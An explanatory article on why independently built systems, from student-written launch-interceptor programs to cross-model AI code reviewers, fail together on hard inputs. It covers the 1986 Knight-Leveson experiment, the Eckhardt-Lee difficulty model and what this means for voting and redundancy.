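# Shared failure on hard and unusual inputs across independently built systems

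## What shared failure is and how it is counted

Shared failure occurs when systems built by separate teams for the same task fail on the same inputs. The subject comes from software engineering. Designers of aircraft, railway signals and reactor controls wanted protection against mistakes in a program's design, which a second copy of the program could not provide because it would contain the same mistakes. Some of them had separate teams write programs from one specification and combined the outputs, usually by majority vote, a method they called N-version programming. Companies now do something similar with AI models, and the practical question is still when a second, separately built system catches what the first one misses.

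In April 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub added a reviewer to its coding assistant, Copilot, that runs on a different family of AI model from the one writing the code, so that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checks the work of Anthropic's Claude. Each family has its own training biases, so a reviewer from another family can spot errors that the first model makes consistently, according to *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (Help Net Security, 2026). GitHub later tested reviews that combined models on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. At a budget of $3 per review, two models from different developers together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best setup with one model (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026).

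The second model helped, but the pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs. If two reviewers each missed 38.7% of bugs independently, they would both miss only about 15%. The comparison is loose because the pair worked to the same $3 budget and neither model ran as it would have alone. To judge whether a third is high, we need each system's own failure rate and the overlap expected by chance.

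### Ten inputs and three systems

An input is one case that a system has to deal with, such as a photograph, a set of radar readings or a job application. A failure matrix shows how failures overlap. It is a table with a row for each input, a column for each system and each failure marked. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) bases its study of commercial AI services on this table and explains it with a hiring example. Ten excellent candidates apply to three companies, and each company wrongly rejects two of them. In the first version below, the companies reject different people.

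**Scattered failures (1 = wrongly rejected)**

| Candidate | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second version they all reject the same two.

**Shared failures (1 = wrongly rejected)**

| Candidate | Company A | Company B | Company C |
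|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every company has a failure rate of 20% in both tables, so anyone who audited the companies one at a time would find no difference between the tables. But in the first table every candidate gets at least two offers, while in the second, candidates 4 and 9 get none.

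A row with two or more failures is a coincident failure. A row on which every available system fails is a systemic failure. The latter term also covers the person behind the input. With three systems, a row with exactly two failures is coincident but not systemic. In the second table, both coincident failures are also systemic.

The 20% figure is correct only if every row is equally common, which is seldom true of real inputs. The usage distribution is how often each input occurs in actual use, and a system's failure rate in service is the share of uses in which it receives an input it gets wrong. Suppose the rows are inputs to three programs, and inputs 4 and 9 each occur once in a thousand uses. Each program in the second table then fails on 0.2% of uses instead of 20%.

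### How much overlap chance would produce

Some coincident failures will occur even between systems whose failures are unrelated. Two systems fail independently if knowing that one has failed on a randomly drawn input does not change the probability that the other has failed on it. Then, with failure rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂

and for k systems

P(all k fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

To count coincident failures among k systems, one first works out how often none or exactly one would fail:

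P(none fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

P(exactly one fails) = the sum, over all systems i, of pᵢ times (1 − pⱼ) for every other system j

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails).

Multiplying the last line by the number of inputs gives the independence baseline, the number of coincident failures to expect if systems with these failure rates failed independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) set out these formulas for student-written programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) use them unchanged for AI-written programs. Toups and colleagues compute the whole distribution (the Poisson-binomial), which gives a separate expected frequency for no failures, one failure, two and so on.

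For three systems that each fail on 20% of ten inputs, the independence baseline is 5.12 inputs with no failure, 3.84 with one, 0.96 with two and 0.08 with three, or about one coincident failure in total. The scattered table has none, which is less overlap than expected under independence, but with only ten inputs this would happen by chance about one time in three. The shared table has two systemic failures, compared with a baseline of 0.08. Two or more systemic failures would happen by chance roughly three times in a thousand.

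The baseline understates systemic failure by a larger factor as systems become more reliable. The three programs that always fail together do so on 0.2% of uses, or two in a thousand. Multiplying their failure rates gives only eight systemic failures in a billion uses, so the true rate is 250,000 times the baseline.

An excess over the baseline can reflect differences in difficulty between inputs, other links between the systems, or both. Toups and colleagues chose independence as their baseline partly because using it does not require deciding whether some inputs are inherently harder than others. They argue that hardness depends on who is attempting the task, and that an input that defeats one class of models may be easy for another class or for people. As a result, their measure does not separate the effect of difficulty from other causes of shared failure. Coincident failure beyond what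 difficulty accounts for is residual dependence, and measuring it takes more than the product rule.

### Independent development and independent failure

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "independent", which can mean that the builders had no contact with each other or that the product rule holds for their systems' failures. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by the reliability researchers Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, the early practitioners of N-version programming seem to have assumed that independent development would lead to independent failure.

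Littlewood and colleagues argue that engineers have to measure the reliability of a pair of programs and can't calculate it by multiplying the two failure rates. Multiplying was appealing because it would require far less testing. To be 99% confident that a protection program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, an engineer has to watch it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in a million, the number rises to about 4.6 million. If failure rates multiplied, two programs tested to one in a thousand would make a one-in-a-million pair after about 4,600 failure-free demands each.

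Keeping the builders apart is also hard. When one team finds a mistake in the specification, the managers send a correction to all the teams, which passes some information between them. Boeing decided against separately written programs for its 777 airliner because the separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which the company regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training text and model lineages among the things that could connect programs from different AI systems, even though those systems never exchange a message.

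Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, model separate development as independent random draws from all the programs that programmers might write. They stress that independent draws do not imply independent failures. If the difficulty function (the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on a given input) varies from input to input, even programs developed in perfect separation will tend to fail together.

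### Votes, backups and alarms

Two systems can fail on the same input and give different wrong outputs. Whether the outputs match matters because engineers combine systems in different ways, and the same pattern of failure can make one combination fail without affecting another.

Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Multi-Version Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, use the term "identical-and-wrong answer" for cases where failing systems give the same wrong output. How often wrong answers match depends partly on how many outputs are possible. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers must match. With eleven possible outputs, ten of them wrong and equally likely, two failing systems would match one time in ten by chance. But systems that share a mistake, such as the same wrong formula, give the same wrong answer regardless of how many outputs are possible.

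Suppose three systems have to compute a quantity whose correct value is 12. The table below gives the result of each arrangement for five possible sets of outputs.

| Outputs | Majority vote | One correct answer is enough | Disagreement alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 7 | correct | succeeds | sounds |
| 12, 7, 9 | no decision | succeeds | sounds |
| 12, 7, 7 | wrong | succeeds | sounds |
| 7, 8, 9 | no decision | fails | sounds |
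| 7, 7, 7 | wrong | fails | silent |

A majority vote among three systems needs two of them to be correct. If two fail with different outputs, there is no majority and the vote returns nothing. If two fail with the same output, they outvote the correct system without any warning. Eckhardt and Lee count both outcomes as failures of the whole arrangement, even though a pilot or a backup might take over in the first case, because they cautiously assume that a critical system may have nothing safe to fall back on. Vouk and McAllister studied a partial remedy called consensus voting, in which the largest group of matching outputs wins and a random choice breaks ties. It can help when there is no majority, but not when the majority is wrong. For example, if five systems split two, two and one, with the correct answer in one of the pairs, a majority vote returns nothing, while consensus voting has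 an even chance of being right.

Other arrangements need only one correct answer. In the reactor protection system that Littlewood and colleagues take as their standard example, two separate channels watch the plant and either can order a shutdown on its own. A job candidate who needs one offer and a customer who can switch to another voice assistant are in the same position. Only systemic failure does harm here, whether or not the wrong outputs match. These arrangements need a way to act on the correct answer without knowing beforehand which system has it. The reactor protection system does this by always giving a shutdown order precedence, so a false order from either channel also goes through.

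A disagreement alarm compares outputs and warns when they differ. Knight and Leveson describe one on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs gave different results. In 2026 Microsoft offers a looser version in its Copilot assistant, in which a GPT model and a Claude model research the same question and a summary lists where they agree and diverge. All of these can catch coincident failure, even of every system at once, as long as the wrong outputs differ, but they give no warning when the wrong outputs are identical. The same weakness affects a popular shortcut in testing, where developers run two programs on many inputs and treat every agreement as correct.

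Code review shows how much it matters how reviewers are combined. A reviewer that misses a bug reports nothing, so all misses look the same, and comparing reviewers cannot reveal a bug they all missed. Copilot's cheapest setting uses four reviewers and a vote, and Help Net Security notes that a bug spotted by only one of them can fall below the threshold. If one reviewer's report were enough, the developer would see that bug, but also more false alarms. Copilot's more expensive settings add another AI reviewer to check the findings. By GitHub's estimate, they also catch more issues, 61% and 67% compared with 57%, but the most expensive setting also uses more reviewers and more models, so the voting rule may account for only part of the difference.

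### Three meanings of "tail"

People who worry about shared failure often say it will occur "in the tail". They may mean inputs that are hard, inputs that are rare, or inputs on which failure has serious consequences.

A hard input is one on which a large share of the systems that might have been built would fail. An atypical input is rare in use or in the data that the systems were built from. How serious a failure is depends on its consequences, and it can depend on the whole row of the failure matrix. For a job candidate, for example, going from no offers to one is usually worth far more than going from one to two.

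Rare inputs can be easy. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 launch-interceptor programs had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. A real radar receives the same echoes from one scan to the next most of the time, but every test case represented an unusual event. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million test cases would represent about twenty years of operation. Yet 23 of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the test cases.

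An input can also be common and hard. A human face showing an emotion is an ordinary sight, but on three of the four sets of face photographs that Toups and colleagues examined, even the best of three commercial services mislabelled more than a quarter of the photographs. On the fourth set, the researchers looked at a sample of the photographs that all three services had got wrong and had no trouble labelling them.

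A failure can have serious consequences even when the input is easy to handle. In reactor protection, genuine emergencies are likely to be months apart and missing one could be disastrous, so the software for the Sizewell B reactor in England had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Yet a given emergency may be one that every competently written program recognises and handles.

One of the three claims about the tail, that systems fail together on hard inputs, is close to true by definition. A hard input is one on which most possible systems fail, so several actual systems are bound to fail on it together. The other two claims, that systems also fail together on rare inputs and on costly ones, could turn out false. Testing them requires a measure of rarity or cost that isn't based on counting failures.

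## The 1986 experiment with 27 separately written programs

By the early 1980s engineers were running pairs of separately written programs in aircraft and railway signals, but no experiment had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. Two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever both programs agreed on it, so they could not detect both programs making the same mistake. In 1981 J. R. Taylor reported that about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe had common faults. Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, built their experiment around a statistical test of independence.

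### The task

The programs had to solve the launch-interceptor problem, which came from an aerospace company and covers one decision in a hypothetical anti-missile system. A program receives up to 100 radar echoes, represented as points on a plane, and a set of numbers and switches that change from case to case. It then works through four steps.

1. It checks fifteen geometric conditions. One holds if two consecutive points lie further apart than a given length, another if three consecutive points don't fit in a circle of a given radius, another if three consecutive points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount.
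2. It combines the conditions in pairs. For each pair, the input specifies whether both conditions must hold, whether one is enough, or whether the pair doesn't matter, in which case the program enters "true". This fills a table of 15 rows and 15 columns.
3. It reduces each row to a single value, which is true if every entry in the row is true or if the input marks that row's condition as irrelevant.
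4. It orders a launch if all fifteen values are true.

The table, the fifteen row values and the launch decision make 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 yes-or-no results. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 differed from the result of a reference program, or if the program crashed. This standard is strict, since only the launch decision would matter in service. It also means that two programs can both fail on the same input by getting different results wrong.

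### The programmers and the million inputs

Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, all in graduate or final-year classes, each wrote one program in Pascal. Their teachers told them not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by electronic mail. If a question exposed a flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. The specification had already been used in an experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove the ambiguities found there, which could otherwise have explained shared mistakes.

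Each student got fifteen worked cases for debugging. Each finished program then had to get a different set of 200 random cases right. If the sets had been the same, any shared fault that those cases triggered would have shown up in every program that had it, and the programmers would have fixed it.

The screening test could still miss faulty programs. The failure rates measured later imply that the worst program had about one chance in seven of passing. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 would pass 98% of the time.

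Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. The reference program used to check their outputs was a twenty-eighth version left over from the earlier experiment, and it had already handled several million test cases. The comparison would miss any fault that the reference program shared with all 27 others, so the true overlap could be larger than the measured one but not smaller.

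### Ten times the expected overlap

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed in a million inputs. (Ron and colleagues say 24 failed at least once, but the 1986 table lists 21.) The median program failed on 97 inputs and the worst, program 22, on 9,656. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. The table below compares the observed counts with the independence baseline. The baseline figures and the observed figures for no failure and one failure were calculated from the 27 published failure counts.

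| Programs failing on the input | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126.3 | 551 |
| Three or more | 0.45 | 704 |

If the programs had failed independently, they would therefore have produced about 127 coincident failures, but they produced ten times as many. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, recalculates the baseline and also gets 127.

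To test whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson computed a z-statistic, which is the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation:

z = (observed − expected) / √(n × P × (1 − P))

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, one million, and P is the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input. The standard deviation is about 11.3, so an excess of 1,128 gives a z of about 100 (the published value is 100.51). A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence. Shape of Code points out that the approximation behind this test is poor for probabilities so close to zero, but the gap is too large for this to change the result.

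The excess grows steeply with the number of programs that fail together. Exactly two programs failed together about four times as often as independence predicts, and three or more did so over 1,500 times as often. Of the inputs on which at least two programs failed, 56% made three or more fail, whereas independence predicts about one in 280.

Programs written by students at different universities failed on the same inputs, so the overlap can't be explained just by students having sat in the same class. Program 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 inputs, and program 3, from Virginia, failed on 94 of them. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.2 inputs. Program 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs, 12 and 14, failed on all of them. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

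### How much a vote still helped

Most failures, however, were not shared. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times, counting each program on each input separately, and 3,756 of those failures (19.8%) occurred on inputs where at least one other program also failed.

That one-fifth average is low largely because program 22 produced half of all the failures and mostly failed by itself. For the other 26 programs, the shared portion of failures was between 27% and 40%, and the published tables don't allow a more exact figure.

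A majority vote removes the failures that occur in only one program. The table of coincident failures can be used to calculate how often every possible trio of programs would fail if two could outvote the third. The average trio would fail on about 37 of the million inputs, compared with 702 for the average single program, or 19 times fewer. The rounded rates that the experimenters later published, 0.00004 and 0.0007, agree with this. If the programs failed independently, the average trio would fail on about one input, or 640 times fewer than a single program.

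Voting greatly improved reliability, eliminating about 95% of the failures, but the remaining failure rate was still 34 times the theoretical figure. An engineer who had certified the system by multiplying failure rates would have badly underestimated how often it would fail.

Larger groups would have done better still. No input caused more than eight programs to fail, so a vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson suggest that a designer might reach a required reliability by adding versions, provided that the designer predicts reliability with a model that allows for coincident failure, such as the one Eckhardt and Lee had just published.

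### Two mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, meaning pieces of program text that make a program fail. About half involved two or more programs. Faults found in only one program tended to be ordinary slips, while the shared faults were more obscure. In one of the ordinary slips, a programmer passing the coordinates of three points to a function typed y[i] instead of y[j], which gave the second point the first point's y-coordinate. This caused 1,297 failures in a million inputs, which is surprisingly few for such a basic error.

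One of them concerned several conditions that require the program to compute an angle and compare it with a limit. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead, which is mathematically sound because a larger angle between 0 and 180 degrees always has a smaller cosine. But the programs had to make all comparisons with a supplied function that used only the six most significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures.

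To see how this goes wrong, suppose the condition holds whenever an angle is not exactly 180 degrees, and the angle is 179.97 degrees.

- In radians the two angles are 3.14107 and 3.14159. They differ in the fifth digit, so the condition holds.
- The cosines are −0.99999986 and −1. To six digits both are −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats the angles as equal and decides that the condition does not hold.

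The cosine of an angle hardly changes near 180 degrees, so six digits are too few to distinguish nearby angles. The four programs with this fault each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it. Surprisingly, the fault made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. That is still far more than expected by chance. Even if all four had failed 206 times, the expected number of coincident failures would be about 0.25 if the programs failed independently.

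The other example concerns three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it lies between the others. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case, so their programs failed to recognise some straight lines.

This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail. The counts differ because the programs used different algorithms, so the same omission affected a different number of inputs in each.

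Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to a poor understanding of geometry. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. They add that the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble.

### Different mistakes on the same input

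In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the failures of every version and located the faults behind them. They found that programmers had sometimes made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. But failures were also correlated between versions whose errors were apparently different. They concluded that some special-case inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

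For example, suppose that three consecutive radar points lie exactly on a line. No circle passes through all three, so a programmer who finds the smallest enclosing circle by drawing one through the points needs a separate rule for this case. The angle at the middle point is exactly 180 degrees, where the cosine shortcut is least reliable. If one programmer mishandled the circle and another the angle, both programs would fail on this input even though they had no faulty line of code in common.

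The experimenters were puzzled at first when faults in totally unrelated parts of the programs caused coincident failures. They came to think that the connection lay in what the programs have to compute for a particular input, according to Knight and Leveson in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Comparing two programs' source code for matching mistakes will therefore miss some of the inputs on which the programs fail together. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a separate study of 20 other programs, also links coincident failures to both conceptually related and unrelated errors.

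*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) gives some idea of what these special cases look like in the launch-interceptor programs, with maps of the inputs on which individual faults cause failure. Knight and Paul Ammann made each map by varying two coordinates in small steps and keeping everything else fixed. The failures formed patches with clear edges, and the program was always wrong inside them. The patches varied enormously in size, so one map needed steps of 0.2 and another needed steps of 0.000001. Two programs fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if different faults produced them.

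### The dispute over method

The best-known critic of the experiment was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the late 1970s. He did not regard the experiment as a test of his method. Avizienis (1990) wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance* that proper development includes explicit requirements for diversity, rules that isolate the teams, and protocols for any communication they need. He thought the 1986 results reflected a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

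Avizienis also had his own results from UCLA, where six teams had written flight-control programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, again with one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu concluded that identical faults were rare and that their results conflicted with those of the 1986 experiment.

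Knight and Leveson replied nearly five years after their first results appeared. They argued that they had followed the method Avizienis's own publications prescribed at the time, and had isolated their programmers as strictly as UCLA had, with some of them 3,000 miles apart. They also denied that the programs were poor. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, far below the 0.27 from an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

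Knight and Leveson's best argument is that UCLA counted identical faults, whereas independence is a property of failures. Programs with different faults can fail together, and programs that share a fault don't always do so. Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. The UCLA run was also too short to settle the matter. It used 1,000 simulated inputs, and the 27 programs of the 1986 experiment would be expected to produce only about one coincident failure in a run of that length.

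The UCLA counts may even suggest the opposite. Identical faults made up 2 of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance and 2 of the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are very small, but they fit the 1986 paper's suggestion that testing catches individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions.

Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected to the way the experiment counted failures. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs produce similar errors, and Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system which returns nothing when it should return an answer has also failed. They had also repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, which would have recovered the correct answer if the programs had made errors in different results. The outcome was identical.

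Whether the students did "real" N-version programming is mostly a dispute about terminology. The conjecture that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults may be right. Nobody had tested it with a controlled comparison, and the 1986 experiment can't refute it. But removing faults need not make the remaining failures independent, since programs that each fail on one input in a million could still fail on the same one.

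The more specific claim that good practice can produce independent failures held up less well. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written using a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. This is stronger evidence than either side's comments about the other's students, but it doesn't show how much a stricter process would reduce the overlap. Brilliant and colleagues think minor changes to how programmers work would make little difference, but they infer this from the kinds of fault they found and did not compare two processes.

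### Small programs, students and unusual events

The programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines. In large systems, many faults lie in the connections between components, which the experiment didn't test. Knight and Leveson argue that companies would more likely duplicate only the small, critical parts of a large system, because few could afford to write the whole system several times. That seems fair as a defense of their choice of problem, but it doesn't extend the result to bigger programs. They limit their conclusion to the application they used.

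The programmers were also not typical of industry. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 21 had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and takes this as a sign that using students raised the failure rates in 1986. More skilled programmers might also share fewer misconceptions about geometry. But the group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that students would make more varied mistakes than professionals, which would mean less overlap in the experiment than in industry. Neither they nor their critics had data on this.

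The experiment's most important limitation for studying rare events is its inputs. The million random cases all represented unusual radar events, so the failure rates are not rates per scan in service. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, with no failures in between, the average program would fail about once every ten days and the average trio about twice a year. Knight and Leveson report that people at Boeing considered the mix of inputs realistic for this application.

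The way the generator drew the points also matters. According to Knight, it distributed the coordinates unevenly between −40 and 40 and rounded them to the nearest tenth. Rounding makes two points much more likely to coincide, or three to lie exactly on a line. With finer coordinates, some of these special cases would almost disappear, and the number of coincident failures could change a good deal even if the programs stayed the same.

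In the experiment, separately written programs failed together on about one in 800 inputs. Every input was an unusual event, so the experiment can't show whether the programs would fail together less often on routine ones.

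## Why differences in difficulty make separate programs fail together

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together ten times as often as they would have by chance. Eckhardt and Lee had given a reason to expect this a year before the result appeared. They used a model of separate development, without any failure data. The model treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that teams might write.

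### From one input to all inputs

The model randomly draws a program, then draws an input from the usage distribution. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of possible programs that fail on input x.

Take a single input x and draw two programs. Each fails on x with probability θ(x). Because the draws are separate, learning that one program has failed doesn't change the chance that the other fails, so the product rule holds for this input:

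P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

In service nobody knows which input will come next, so the figure that matters is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. If E stands for that average, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The product rule gives the term (E[θ])². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It equals the average of θ² minus the square of the average θ, so the equation rearranges the definition of variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use has the same difficulty. Two randomly drawn programs therefore fail independently only in that case, and otherwise they fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

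Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land on tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands on tails half the time, so the product rule gives 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the conditions favour tails.

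A program's failure is the same sort of hint, as Littlewood and colleagues explain. It makes it more likely that the input is a difficult one, and this raises the chance that another program will fail too:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

It would be very strange for every input to be equally difficult. If programs failed on one input in a thousand on average, every input, even the most trivial, would have to make exactly one possible program in a thousand fail. Eckhardt and Lee point out that engineers who multiply failure rates assume constant difficulty without noticing. They also warn against reading a low failure rate as a sign of independence. Excellent programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts if their few failures fall on the same few inputs. Even poor programs that fail on half of all inputs would fail independently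 if θ were 0.5 for every input.

### Where the double failures occur

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5.

- One program fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599.
- Two programs fail together with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025.
- The product rule gives 0.00599² ≈ 0.000036, so the programs fail together about 70 times as often as independence predicts.

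Before either program runs, there is a 1% chance that the input is hard. If the first program fails, that chance rises to 83%, because hard inputs account for 0.005 of its 0.00599 failure rate. The second program then has about a 42% chance of failing, up from 0.6%. If both programs fail, there is a 99.96% chance that the input is hard.

Shared failures are concentrated on hard inputs because the chance that two programs both fail on an input is the square of the chance that one does. In this example, a hard input is 500 times as likely as an easy one to make one program fail, 250,000 times as likely to make two fail, and 125 million times as likely to make three fail.

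The effect was milder in the 1986 experiment. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reports that the average Virginia program failed on 0.043% of the test inputs and the average Irvine program on 0.084%. On average, a Virginia program and an Irvine program failed together on 0.0011% of the inputs, 30 times what the product rule gives. So when a Virginia program failed on an input, an Irvine program had about a 2.5% chance of failing on it too, compared with 0.084% across all inputs.

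The share of hard inputs also makes a big difference. The next table keeps the two values of θ and changes only that share.

| Share of inputs that are hard | One program fails | Two fail together | Multiple of the product rule | Single failures on hard inputs | Double failures on hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.105% | 0.0026% | 24 | 5% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.599% | 0.25% | 70 | 83% | 99.96% |
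| All | 50% | 25% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

When only one input in 10,000 is hard, hard inputs cause about 5% of a single program's failures but nearly all the double failures. A developer reading that program's failure log could easily overlook the hard inputs. When every input is hard, two programs fail together on a quarter of inputs, exactly as the product rule predicts. So a test set of equally hard inputs would show no excess over the baseline, even though a second program would be of little use on it.

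Nothing connects the two programs in any of these cases. The product rule holds within the easy inputs and within the hard ones. Both programs fail together on one easy input in a million and on one hard input in four. The excess double failures come entirely from mixing the two groups, so residual dependence, in the sense used earlier, is zero.

A concentration of shared failures on hard inputs is not evidence that the teams copied each other, learned from the same textbook or had any other common influence, because the model produces the same pattern without any such influence. To detect one, a researcher would have to show that programs fail together more often than θ² on inputs of known difficulty.

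The model predicts shared failure on hard inputs, whether or not they are rare. The hard inputs in the example are rare only by assumption. If the common inputs were hard and the rare ones easy, double failures would occur mostly on the common ones. The equations also don't account for how serious a failure is.

### How many programs a vote needs

Eckhardt and Lee wanted to know how much differences in difficulty would reduce the benefit of combining programs by majority vote. They had no measurements of θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, about 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail. The rest have difficulties from 0.01 to 0.10 and become rarer as they get harder, so even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000.

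If the failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail less than once in ten billion inputs, an improvement of more than five orders of magnitude. With the made-up distribution, the vote fails about 2.3 times in a million, an improvement of about two orders of magnitude. A designer would need 17 programs instead of five to get below one failure in a billion.

Here too the failures shift towards the hardest inputs. Inputs with θ of 0.05 or more make up 0.06% of uses. They cause 18% of a single program's failures but 58% of the failures of the five-program vote.

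More reliable programs can need a larger vote. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's made-up cases, the average program fails on only 5.5 inputs in a million, which makes it 37 times as reliable, but a few inputs cause 15% of programs to fail. Reaching one failure in a billion then takes 21 programs.

Voting stops helping on an input where half of all possible programs fail. In the earlier example, hard inputs had θ = 0.5, so a majority vote of any size has an even chance of failing on them, and its overall failure rate cannot fall below 0.5%. When θ is above one half, adding voters makes failure more likely because most of them will probably be wrong. At θ = 0.6, one program fails 60% of the time, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a vote of 21 fails 83% of the time.

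A good average can hide the harm. Suppose again that 99% of inputs have θ = 0.001, but the hard 1% now have θ = 0.6.

| Programs voting | Failure rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.699% |
| 3 | 0.648% |
| 5 | 0.683% |
| 7 | 0.710% |
| 21 | 0.826% |

Three programs do slightly better than one because voting removes nearly all failures on easy inputs. Adding more programs gains little on those inputs and steadily increases failures on hard ones. With seven programs, the vote already fails more often than a single program does, although the average program is right more than 99% of the time. An average failure rate below one half is enough to ensure that voting helps when hardware components fail independently, but not when programs are written separately.

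Eckhardt and Lee thought it might be highly unlikely that an input would make most programs fail, and they proved that voting helps on average if θ never exceeds one half. In the 1986 experiment, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, which is consistent with their view. The problem also disappears when the system needs only one correct answer. Extra programs then always help, though slowly on the hardest inputs. At θ = 0.6, five programs all fail about 8% of the time.

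### Giving the teams different methods

So far both teams have drawn from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when a manager makes them work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or ways of testing. This is forced diversity. Each method has its own population of possible programs and so its own difficulty function, θA or θB. For a given input, the two programs still fail independently. Averaged over inputs, the joint failure rate is

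P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for method B. A variance can't be negative but a covariance can, so two programs built with different methods could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

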